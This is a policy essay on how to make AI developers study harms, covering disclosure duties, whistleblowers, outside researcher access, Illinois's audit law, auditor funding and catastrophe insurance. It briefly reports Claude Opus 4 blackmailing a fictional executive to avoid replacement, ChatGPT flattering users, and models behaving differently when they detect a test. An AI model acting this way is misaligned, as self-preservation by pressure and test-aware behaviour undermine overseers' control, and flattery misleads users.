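AI developers have also published results that Meta would probably have kept quiet. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's about 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Earlier that year Anthropic published experiments in which its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. OpenAI's account of the update that made ChatGPT flatter users was franker than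 anything Meta said about its surveys of teenagers before they leaked.

These disclosures probably harmed the companies less than a bad result from Project Mercury would have harmed Meta. OpenAI released its figures along with evidence that a new version of ChatGPT handled such conversations better. Anthropic's experiment found the same behavior in models from several other developers, so it gave customers little reason to switch. It would be harder for a developer to disclose that a feature people love makes many of them lonelier, if it had no easy fix and its rivals had not studied the question. Developers could test for this with an experiment on their own users, and outsiders would not necessarily know if one had done so and disliked the result.

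Universities can't easily check how AI products affect people in use. Strauss and colleagues, who documented how little research covers this, report that partnerships between developers and universities usually limit what the academics can see and let the company approve what they publish. Some of the developers' own monitoring also has gaps. Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study conversations without exposing users' identities, covered people who used Anthropic's app but not the customers of businesses that build on its models.

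### A duty to test as well as to publish

In the example of the hidden fault, a developer that has to publish everything would lose 7 by testing, so a penalty of just over 7 for not testing would persuade it to test. The law would also need a penalty for hiding results, because otherwise the developer would test and then hide the fault. Publishing the fault once it has been found costs the developer 50, so if a regulator catches one hidden result in four, the penalty for hiding has to exceed 200.

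The developer should not choose the test. Suppose a weaker test also costs 1 but misses the fault half the time. The chance of a bad result falls to 10%, and the developer's expected loss falls from 7 to 1.5. Any company allowed to choose would pick the weaker test, and buyers would reward it for a clean result, even though that result would be weaker evidence that the product had no fault. Strauss and colleagues point out that medicines, cars and aircraft all have independent testing and compulsory disclosure, which AI lacks. It is easier to write a standard test for brakes than for a chatbot's effect on lonely people, so a regulator might do better to require a good experiment than a particular score.

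Meta's settlement with the states will give an independent auditor access to the company's staff, systems, internal documents and raw data, to assess whether Meta has made the changes it agreed to and whether they work. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes a researcher who fears that the states will have to keep the reports confidential, so that parents never see the data. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the public will get summaries and that the auditor's access excludes legally privileged material. That exclusion could matter a great deal if companies run sensitive research through their lawyers.

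The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. This should discourage exaggerated claims like those about "Take a Break". But Meta can comply by saying less, so the ban doesn't encourage it to investigate.

Other terms address Meta's fear of losing users to rivals. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the default limit for teenagers on Meta's apps is two hours a day, which will fall to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. About $5 billion of the payment also depends on competitors accepting comparable obligations. Meta has less to lose from the stricter limit because teenagers could not avoid it by switching apps. A regulator could take the same approach to research by requiring every developer with a popular chatbot to run the same experiment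 and publish the results in the same month, so that no company would face bad publicity alone.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Much of what the public knows about Meta's research began with documents that employees took out of the company. Laws that protect such employees make hidden results more likely to become public.

Whistleblower protections on their own can also make companies more cautious about looking for problems. Suppose that the developer in the example may legally stay silent, but that a leak would cost it 80, because people would be angry about the secrecy as well as the fault. Testing is worth 3 to the developer if there is no chance of a leak, and 1.6 less for every ten percentage points added to the chance that a bad result leaks. Once that chance passes about 19%, the developer does better by not testing. Whistleblower protection therefore works best alongside a duty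 to test.

Legal protection for employees who report harm also has to cover harms that are not catastrophic. California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons. A finding that a chatbot makes teenagers more anxious would not count as one. Other laws may protect employees who report crimes, but ending an unwelcome study is usually not a crime. Even when employees speak publicly, it can be hard for outsiders to judge a dispute about who may say what, as with OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

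### Data and legal protection for outside researchers

A company's wish not to know matters less if outsiders can do the research. Strauss and colleagues want developers to give researchers structured access to records of how people use the developers' products. Businesses already use standard software to log what their AI systems do, so developers could offer the data in a common format. The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study certain risks to society.

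Conversation records are more intimate than most social media data, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. To protect privacy, researchers could run their calculations on the developer's computers and take away only the totals. Developers also fear that shared data will end up in a lawsuit, so Strauss and colleagues think some protection from liability is probably necessary. This protection should be narrow. It could bar lawsuits over the sharing itself but still let victims sue over harm that the data reveals. Broader protection would remove one of the developer's main reasons to fix whatever caused the harm.

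Records alone could not have answered Project Mercury's question, because they can show that heavy users are unhappy but not why. Finding the cause requires an experiment that changes what people do and measures the effect. Outsiders can run some of these experiments without permission, as Allcott and colleagues did when they paid people to leave Facebook, but only a developer can give a random half of its users a less agreeable chatbot. A right to propose such experiments, subject to approval by an independent ethics board, would let researchers test causes in ways that data access alone doesn't allow. Meta's settlement creates an independent foundation for research on teenagers' wellbeing, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026). The foundation's research will be much more useful if Meta has to cooperate with its experiments.

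To find out whether a chatbot will help someone hurt themselves, outside researchers have to ask it to, which may break the developer's terms of use. The developer can then close their accounts or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and report faults responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. They also suggested letting independent bodies, such as universities, help decide who qualifies, because a developer might decide that its harshest critics were not acting in good faith.

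These promises would burden developers very little, and they would help with work that lacks only funding or permission. They are less dependable for work that conflicts with developers' profits, because a developer can withdraw a voluntary promise after the first damaging paper. A law could make the protection permanent, but it would still cover only what researchers can learn by questioning a model. They can learn how readily a model flatters them this way, but not how a year of flattery affects its users.

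## Compulsory audits in Illinois and who should pay the auditor

A law can stop developers from refusing outside checks or backing out of them later. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require leading developers to have an annual independent audit. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and experience with pollution audits in India suggests that this can make an audit nearly worthless.

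### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large developers, and Illinois went further by adding the audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 for the bill in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

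The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that meet two conditions. The company must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, an amount of computing that few organisations can afford. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

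From January 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models inside the company. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

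The yearly audit checks whether the developer has met these duties, which include following its own framework. The auditor has to explain its methods, describe any important departures and assess the company's internal controls, but it does not have to test a model. NPR reported in the autumn that no law requires outside evaluation, which is correct if "evaluation" means testing a model.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. Illinois's annual auditors won't face that deadline, but they may discover that a developer broke a promise months after the model has gone on sale.

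The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Readers will therefore learn more about redactions than they could from the OpenAI pilot, although the developer, not the auditor, writes the description. State officials also get the redacted copy, and the Act gives them no clear right to see the full report.

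An auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models. The developer may pay the auditor, as long as the payment does not depend on the audit's results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether Accenture, which helps Anthropic win business customers, could audit Anthropic.

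### A small penalty for broken promises

A developer that fails to get an audit, or breaks its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a developer expected an audit to cost $2 million and the findings to cost another $10 million in lost business, it would save $11 million by skipping the audit and paying the maximum fine for a first violation.

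Few developers are likely to do that, because anyone could see that the report was missing from the company's website. Fear of bad publicity will probably do more than the fine to make developers hire an auditor, but it gives them much less reason to hire a good one, since most outsiders can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

The Act also gives developers a reason to promise less. One developer's framework might commit it to a laboratory study of virus risks before every launch, while another's says only that the company will consider biological risks as appropriate. If both launch a model without a study, the auditor has to report a serious departure by the first company and perhaps none by the second. A duty to publish bad results can discourage testing in a similar way. Publishing the frameworks may limit the problem, because critics can compare them and a developer that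 changes its own has to publish a justification within 30 days. But the Act sets no minimum level of safety that a framework must achieve.

The audit does not cover much of the work that conflicts most sharply with developers' profits. If a flattering chatbot makes millions of people slightly lonelier, it does so without any single incident that injures 50 people, so a developer could pass every audit without studying whether its chatbot has this effect.

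The Act protects employees responsible for handling the gravest risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company. It does not extend this protection to reports made to auditors. Other laws may protect an employee who talks to an auditor, but after the dismissals at OpenAI, an employee might want clearer protection before doing so.

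### California, Europe and Washington

In September 2026 California passed two laws that prepare for audits without requiring any. One, SB 813, requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization", an official status for bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any company to hire such an organisation. Those that do may pay it at market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The office of the bill's sponsor, Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

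The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must join it before they can sell audits of a company's controls for complying with California's AI rules. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Earlier versions of the bill, listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law stops them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way, so an auditor who hopes to join the company later still has a reason to be lenient.

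The European Union comes closer to requiring tests of the models themselves. NPR reports that the EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluation, while *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that the Code of Practice under the Act requires independent assessments in some cases. Both are right, because developers choose whether to sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

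The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers that sign it to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most advanced models for severe risks. A developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed an assessment, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The exception for failed searches is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer that dislikes outside evaluation little reason to search hard.

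US Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its main provisions include independent verification organisations, according to CNBC. The idea comes from Fathom, a policy non-profit that helped draft the bill. Fathom wants the government to license these organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. If Congress passed a law requiring audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, the state could accept compliance with the federal law in place of its own.

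For now, the nearest thing to a national rule is the one-page accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", and it does not specify how the evaluators should be funded or how much they may see.

| Measure | Is an outside check compulsory? | What is checked | Who chooses and pays | What the public sees | Penalty |
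|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer's safety duties, including its own framework | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | No | AI risks, if a company asks | The company may choose and pay | The criteria for auditors | An auditor may lose its official status |
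| California AB 1405 | No | Controls for complying with state law | The law doesn't change the usual practice | A register of auditors | Removal from the register; possible legal action |
| EU Code of Practice | For companies that sign, with exceptions | Severe risks from the most advanced models | The developer chooses; payment left open | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | None for leaving the Code; fines for breaking the AI Act |
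| FRONTIER Act | Not yet law | Safety criteria | Unclear | Unclear | None until it passes |
| White House accord | No | Safety practices | Left open | Left open | None |

More laws are likely. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using verification organisations, and Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in MLex (2026), expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". The existing measures that address payment let the developer pay.

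### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as developers will in Illinois. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

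Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed the rules for them in four ways:

1. Each plant got an auditor chosen at random and could not replace it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

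The other plants carried on as before, and their audits were largely false. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Suspiciously many reported readings were just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more honestly only at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

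The plants with the new audits also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with how widely readings vary from plant to plant. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had good reason to, because the regulator could close a plant with very high readings, and an honest report made closure more likely.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central pool might get much less than the 80% improvement.

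### What would work for AI audits

A little arithmetic shows why the changes probably depend on one another. Compared with a superficial audit that pleases the client, a careful and honest one costs the auditor *e* in extra work and *V* in future business. A superficial audit carries a risk too. If there is a chance *q* that a recheck exposes it, and exposure would cost the auditor *L* in fines or lost work, honesty pays when

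*q* × *L* > *V* + *e*

Suppose an auditor would lose $10 million of future fees by upsetting a developer and would spend an extra $1 million on careful work. If rechecks expose one bad audit in five, exposure has to cost the auditor more than $55 million to deter a bad audit, which would bankrupt most evaluators. When someone else assigns the auditor, the developer can no longer punish it by hiring another, so *V* falls to zero and a loss of just over $5 million is enough. But without rechecks *q* is zero, and even an auditor that the developer can't punish can save $1 million by doing a poor job. A bonus for accuracy adds to the left-hand side, so the penalty can be smaller.

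Random assignment is harder with so few qualified auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and most specialise. If three can judge whether a model would help someone make a virus, and one is excluded because it has a contract with the developer, the draw is between two. Random assignment would still help, because the developer would not decide which of them got the next job. Each new auditor means more people who know the developer's trade secrets, so a draw every three or four years, rather than every year, would be a reasonable compromise.

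A test of a model is in one way easier to recheck than a chimney's emissions. Smoke changes from hour to hour, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model so that a second evaluator can put the same questions to it. Honest evaluators may still get different results, however. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A heavy penalty for every disagreement would therefore punish careful evaluators as well as dishonest ones. In Illinois, the auditor will mostly judge documents and procedures, so there will also be few measurements to repeat.

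Paying evaluators for accuracy requires someone to know the right answer. A regulator could arrange this by giving evaluators a model with a planted fault, like the model organisms that some developers study, and paying a bonus to those who found it. This would test skill as well as honesty, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose unintentionally.

Gujarat also had a legal limit on pollution, so an honest auditor could show that a plant was breaking the law. Nobody has yet written such a limit for AI. Even an honest auditor in Illinois can therefore show only that a developer broke a promise, and only if the promise was specific enough to check.

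### Four ways to pay

Audits can be funded by fees from the audited developer, a levy on all developers, taxes or donations. The next table compares these options, on the assumption that whoever runs the levy also chooses the auditor.

| Who pays | Independence from the developer | Who bears the cost | Supply of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Weak, because it can hire someone else next time | The audited company | Can grow quickly, since fees attract large firms |
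| A levy that fills a pool | Strong, if developers do not control the pool | All the developers it covers | Can grow steadily on predictable income |
| The state | Strong, but exposed to politics | Taxpayers | Limited by budgets and public-sector pay |
| Donors | Strong, except where evaluators need the developer's favour | Charities and rich individuals | Limited by donors' interest and by hiring |

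Having the developer pay is the easiest system to start, and it puts the cost on the company that creates the risk. It also brings in accounting and consulting firms with staff to spare. Koivula and Tlaie warn against it, citing Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed in the early 2000s. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

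The safeguards in Illinois and California would not prevent this. Both states ban fees that depend on the result, but a developer can pay a critical auditor in full and replace it the following year. Illinois could reduce the problem by making developers keep an auditor for a fixed term, say four years, unless the state agreed to a change. The auditor would have less reason to fear being replaced during the term, though it might still hope for another term.

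A levy removes the problem if somebody other than the developer picks the auditor. Illinois already has most of what it would need, because the Act makes each large developer pay a share of the state's cost of administering it. The state could add the cost of the audits to that bill and choose the auditors itself. Developers would pay roughly what they would have paid anyway, plus the cost of running the scheme. Repeating a fifth of the work in every audit as a check would add about 20% to the cost of the audits, and if the auditors could not predict which fifth, they would have to do all of it carefully.

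Paying the auditor from taxes also separates it from the developer, but makes the public subsidise companies that can easily afford the expense. If an audit cost $10 million, the whole 2026 budget of America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would cover only one. Governments also struggle to match developers' salaries, though Britain's AI Security Institute has hired a large technical team.

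Donors already pay for METR, which has been willing to criticise developers. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to sustain a large system of assessment. The amount is less of a worry than when they wrote in July 2025, because donors have since promised METR far more. But the support is still unpredictable, and a legal duty to have an annual audit can't depend on whether a foundation renews a grant. Donors' money would do more good on questions that the law doesn't require anyone to ask.

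### Koivula and Tlaie's fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pool called the AI Assessment Fund, to which each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Leading companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid between about $10 million and $50 million. They compare this to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Five developers paying the minimum would raise $50 million a year, more than four times the total size of the AI Safety Fund. Capital spending has grown since, so the same percentage would now raise more.

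The fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, and would decide which assessors were qualified and which methods they could use. Assessors could work with the same developer only for a set period. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and developers that retaliated would face sanctions. These last rules address pressures that a central fund alone would not remove, since a developer can still obstruct an assessor it doesn't pay.

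The plan's main weakness is that it starts with voluntary contributions. A developer could stay out, free-ride on the others' contributions and avoid an unwelcome assessment, so perhaps only the careful developers would join. A compulsory levy would solve this, and Illinois shows that a state can at least make developers pay for their own regulation.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the charge, because a company that builds data centres would pay a great deal, while a developer that rents the same computers from a cloud provider might pay very little. A charge based on the computing used to train each model would be fairer, and developers already have to track this to know whether the Illinois Act covers them.

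The other difficulty is who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, and they cite the independent management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent. But the Forum, whose board consists of developers' employees, had already taken over that fund by the time they wrote. If the Forum also ran the assessment fund, the companies would be choosing their auditors jointly instead of separately. Having a regulator appoint the auditors, or drawing them at random from a list of qualified assessors, would avoid this.

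### Paperwork and legal shields

Critics of compulsory audits fear that the audits will become mere paperwork. Gujarat's old system supports this fear, since plants had to submit audits for more than a decade and the reports were mostly useless. The California Chamber of Commerce made a related argument against AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, a service that summarises public meetings, the Chamber's Laura Bennett called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards and nobody has a proper way to judge an auditor's quality. She warned that a register without clear standards would encourage questionable audits and create distrust.

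Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who spoke in favour of the bill, said that businesses could not function without audited accounts and that registered auditors could create similar public confidence in AI. The comparison is only partly convincing, because accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, whereas no such rules exist for deciding whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

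Some of the work does not need such rules. An auditor can already establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether it ran them before the launch, and whether the published results match the internal ones. Illinois could start with these questions and leave broader judgements until the standards improve. California's working groups, which will include safety experts and engineers from competing companies, have until 2028 to help improve them. An audit system that has become a formality can also recover. In Gujarat, many of the same auditors began to report truthfully once they had a reason to.

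A second fear is that an audit will protect the developer in court. The versions of California's law in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that lawmakers first proposed giving developers a defence against claims for injury or damage if an approved body had certified the model. They then reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. The final law has neither. A court may consider the audit as evidence, but the audit does not decide the case.

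The change also makes dishonest audits less attractive. If a developer faced a $60 million claim with a 50% chance of losing, a certificate that cut that chance to 10% would lower the expected cost from $30 million to $6 million, making the certificate worth $24 million. The developer would pay a lot for an auditor that was sure to grant one. A lenient auditor is worth much less when the certificate is only one piece of evidence and the other side can show that the audit was careless.

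Audits might also shield large developers from smaller competitors. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only 0.05% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. Illinois largely avoids this by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less. The California laws that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed don't require audits, so those endorsements don't show that either company wants to use audits to burden its rivals. OpenAI has said it would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments. Whether a federal law burdened smaller rivals would depend on where Congress set the threshold.

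## Compulsory insurance for AI developers

In Illinois, a developer that breaks its own safety framework risks a fine of $1 million for the first violation. A lawsuit over the resulting damage could cost it thousands of times as much. Trout wants to go further and require developers to buy insurance against catastrophes. Each developer would then pay for its risks every year, before any disaster, and its insurer would lose money if the developer caused a catastrophe. Trout argues that such an insurer would pay for shared research that no single developer finds worthwhile. It might also require tests that developers would rather avoid.

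### What liability misses

Liability turns part of *b*, the benefit that safety work brings to other people, into part of *g*, the developer's own gain. Suppose a coding agent has a 50% chance of wiping outsiders' records, which would cost them $30 million. Preventing this is worth $15 million to the outsiders. If they can sue and recover everything, it is worth just as much to the developer. If they can prove the cause only one time in five, the developer expects to pay $3 million and has no reason to spend more than that on prevention.

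Liability is easiest to prove when one agent does obvious damage on a known day. Trout accepts that courts struggle with harm that is thinly spread or has many causes. Harm that takes decades to appear is also difficult. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed. A manager who expects to change jobs before anyone sues has little reason to prevent the harm.

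The largest disasters create another problem, because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $10 billion. A developer with $50 billion in assets expects to pay only $0.5 billion, so it will spend no more than that on prevention. Society would gain a net $8 billion from a $2 billion safeguard that removed the danger, but the developer would leave it out. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof.

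This calculation ignores what the owners would lose in a bankruptcy besides the assets. If they expect future profits worth another $450 billion, a 1% chance of ruin costs them $5 billion, and the safeguard becomes worthwhile. Trout cites a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which fear of a ruinous lawsuit can make a company very careful. But a company that is more afraid of running out of money than of such a lawsuit takes even less care than its assets alone would suggest. This may well be true of a start-up that has to impress investors every year.

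Trout also asked whether real developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could. Several start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors putting in more money. These estimates date from 2025, and both companies have grown a great deal since. Trout had previously treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem, but now thinks that the race for customers and the spillovers from research matter more. That is reasonable for a disaster that costs $20 billion, but not for one that costs $1,000 billion, because that would bankrupt almost any developer.

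### When insurers reduce harm

A company that has passed a risk to an insurer has less reason to avoid it, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer more than offsets this effect by inspecting its customers, charging careless ones more, refusing to cover the worst or finding safer ways to work. An insurer that does none of these things can still make a good profit if it predicts the average cost of claims correctly.

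Trout finds that insurers try hardest when they specialise and have a few large customers. People in the industry said that policies over about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. An insurer that sells small policies in a new market can adjust its prices as claims come in, but it can't learn this way about a disaster that might bankrupt it. Studies of pollution insurance fit the pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution has sometimes led companies to pollute more, while cover for large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to reduce them.

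Nuclear power is Trout's most important example. American Nuclear Insurers, a commercial insurer, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and sets each plant's premium according to an engineering rating. It was already insuring plant operators against claims from the public when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Nobody knows how many other accidents it had helped to prevent.

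After Three Mile Island, plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin the whole industry's reputation. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual accepts only members of the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself, but federal regulators also became stricter after the accident, so the mutual wasn't solely responsible for the success. The institute also relied on those regulators. It once got two executives of a plant owner dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal agency, which can revoke a plant's licence. Regulators have no similar power over American AI developers, who don't need a licence.

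Insurance against cyberattacks has a more mixed record. Insurers often require their customers to use safer login methods. But an insurer can save money by helping a customer avoid blame, and legal scholars have found that some cyber insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging information about a breach.

### Why a shared insurer would pay for research

Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and each has $2 billion of cover. A research programme that costs $30 million a year would cut each developer's risk to 0.5%. If each developer had a different insurer, each insurer would save $10 million a year in expected claims, and none would pay for the programme alone. A single insurer covering all five would save $50 million a year, so it would pay for the programme. Its annual spending would be two and a half times the total size of the AI Safety Fund.

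A single insurer also keeps more of the savings from making its customers safer. When one of several competing insurers makes a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium the next year without having paid for the improvement. If the single insurer is a mutual, the savings go back to the developers. American car insurers compete but still jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles, because safer cars save them money whoever makes them. Trout regards such cooperation as the exception.

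Like a club of developers, the insurer would still fund too little research. If each catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion, the research programme is worth $25 billion a year to society, but the insurer would spend at most $50 million on it. Trout also accepts that insurers would not fund speculative new kinds of AI unrelated to their customers' current products, so safety by design would still need grants.

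Insurance could also help with research that conflicts with developers' profits, because an ordinary insurer loses nothing when a safer product sells badly. If a study of a dangerous feature would cost the developer $50 million in profit but save the insurer $5 million in claims, the insurer would want the study and could make it a condition of cover. A mutual insurer is less likely to insist on it, because developers would own the mutual and vote for its board. Trout prefers a mutual, partly because its members gain directly from research that prevents accidents, but an insurer that developers don't own seems better for studies they would rather avoid.

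### What insurers cover and how they set prices

At the end of 2025, ordinary business insurance probably covered most of the trouble that AI had caused so far, such as invented facts and copied text. Few policies mentioned AI, so much of this cover was accidental, and insurers had begun to withdraw it as losses rose. Verisk, which supplies standard wording for American policies, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. Munich Re, Chubb and several start-ups had meanwhile begun to sell cover designed for AI. Trout sees little reason to make companies buy this kind of cover, since a market for it already exists. (Trout's employer is one of the start-ups, so this conclusion runs against its commercial interest.)

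Policies offered little cover for catastrophes, because they almost always excluded war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they capped the payment for any single claim. Trout concluded from conversations with insurers that a few might cover up to several hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payment. Probably nobody would offer cover much beyond $500 million.

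At these prices, a developer would pay $6 million to $10 million a year for $100 million of cover, while a typical cyber policy of that size costs $50,000 to $500,000. A premium of 10% would be fair if the insurer expected to pay the full amount once every ten years. But charging that much doesn't necessarily mean that insurers expect AI catastrophes that often, because they generally charge more when they know less about a risk.

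An insurer without records of past losses can model how a disaster would unfold, as insurers already do for hurricanes and terrorism. It can also use rough signs of risk, such as the developer's size and the industries that use its models. Trout thinks insurers do this fairly well for dangers they have thought of. For example, life insurers had modelled pandemics before Covid-19 and coped with it, but business interruption insurers had not, and lost heavily.

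Trout also points to NotPetya, a cyberattack in 2017 that cost insurers about $3 billion. Claims on American cyber policies that year still came to only 32% of premiums. That figure may leave out part of the attack's cost, which weakens the evidence. Cyber insurers had excluded or capped many of the worst losses, and the drug company Merck did not settle its $1.4 billion claim until 2024.

### Trout's proposed mandate

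Since hardly anyone sells large policies for AI catastrophes, Trout wants to create a market by law. The few leading developers would each have to buy perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for a short list of catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. The insurer could not exclude anything on the list, and would need a high financial strength rating so developers could not press it to charge too little.

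Developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. If Google could insure itself this way, it would have no outside insurer to satisfy and no new reason to share research. Regulators would encourage developers to form a mutual. If the developers failed to agree, regulators would make insurance companies cover them jointly, probably at a higher price.

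Trout contrasts this with a broader law that would require many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accidents. Insurers would compete for those customers, exclude catastrophes if they could and make little effort to reduce risk.

If insurers charged 6% to 10% for the larger policies too, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year, which a leading developer could afford. But $2 billion is only 0.2% of the harm in the $1,000 billion disaster example, so the policy would barely change how much victims could recover. For disasters that large, any substantial benefit from the mandate would have to come from the insurer's inspections and research.

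### The state as insurer of last resort

In 2024, Trout proposed that the government insure harm that no private insurer can cover. Developers would pay the government a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing. An agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, surveyed regularly, would estimate how likely they were. For example, a 1% chance of $1,000 billion in harm would mean a fee of $10 billion. A developer that could halve the risk for $2 billion would do so, because it would save $5 billion in fees.

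Because the government collects the fee in advance, the scheme could work even for the risk of human extinction, after which nobody would be left to sue. The fee has to depend on the risk. The American government once charged nuclear plants for similar protection based on their maximum output, which gave operators no reason to run them more carefully. Trout proposes spending some of the money on safety research through quadratic financing.

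Nobody can check a forecast of a disaster that has not happened. Trout would therefore pay the experts by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer then earns a score of

log (actual share of experts who gave it / share that the experts predicted)

Suppose the experts predict, on average, that 20% of them will put the risk above 1%, and 30% do. Those 30% each score log(30/20), or about 0.41. The other 70%, whose answer was predicted to be given by 80%, each score log(70/80), or about −0.13. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so an expert who believes the risk is high expects that answer to be more common than the group predicts. That expert does best by giving it, as long as most of the others are honest too.

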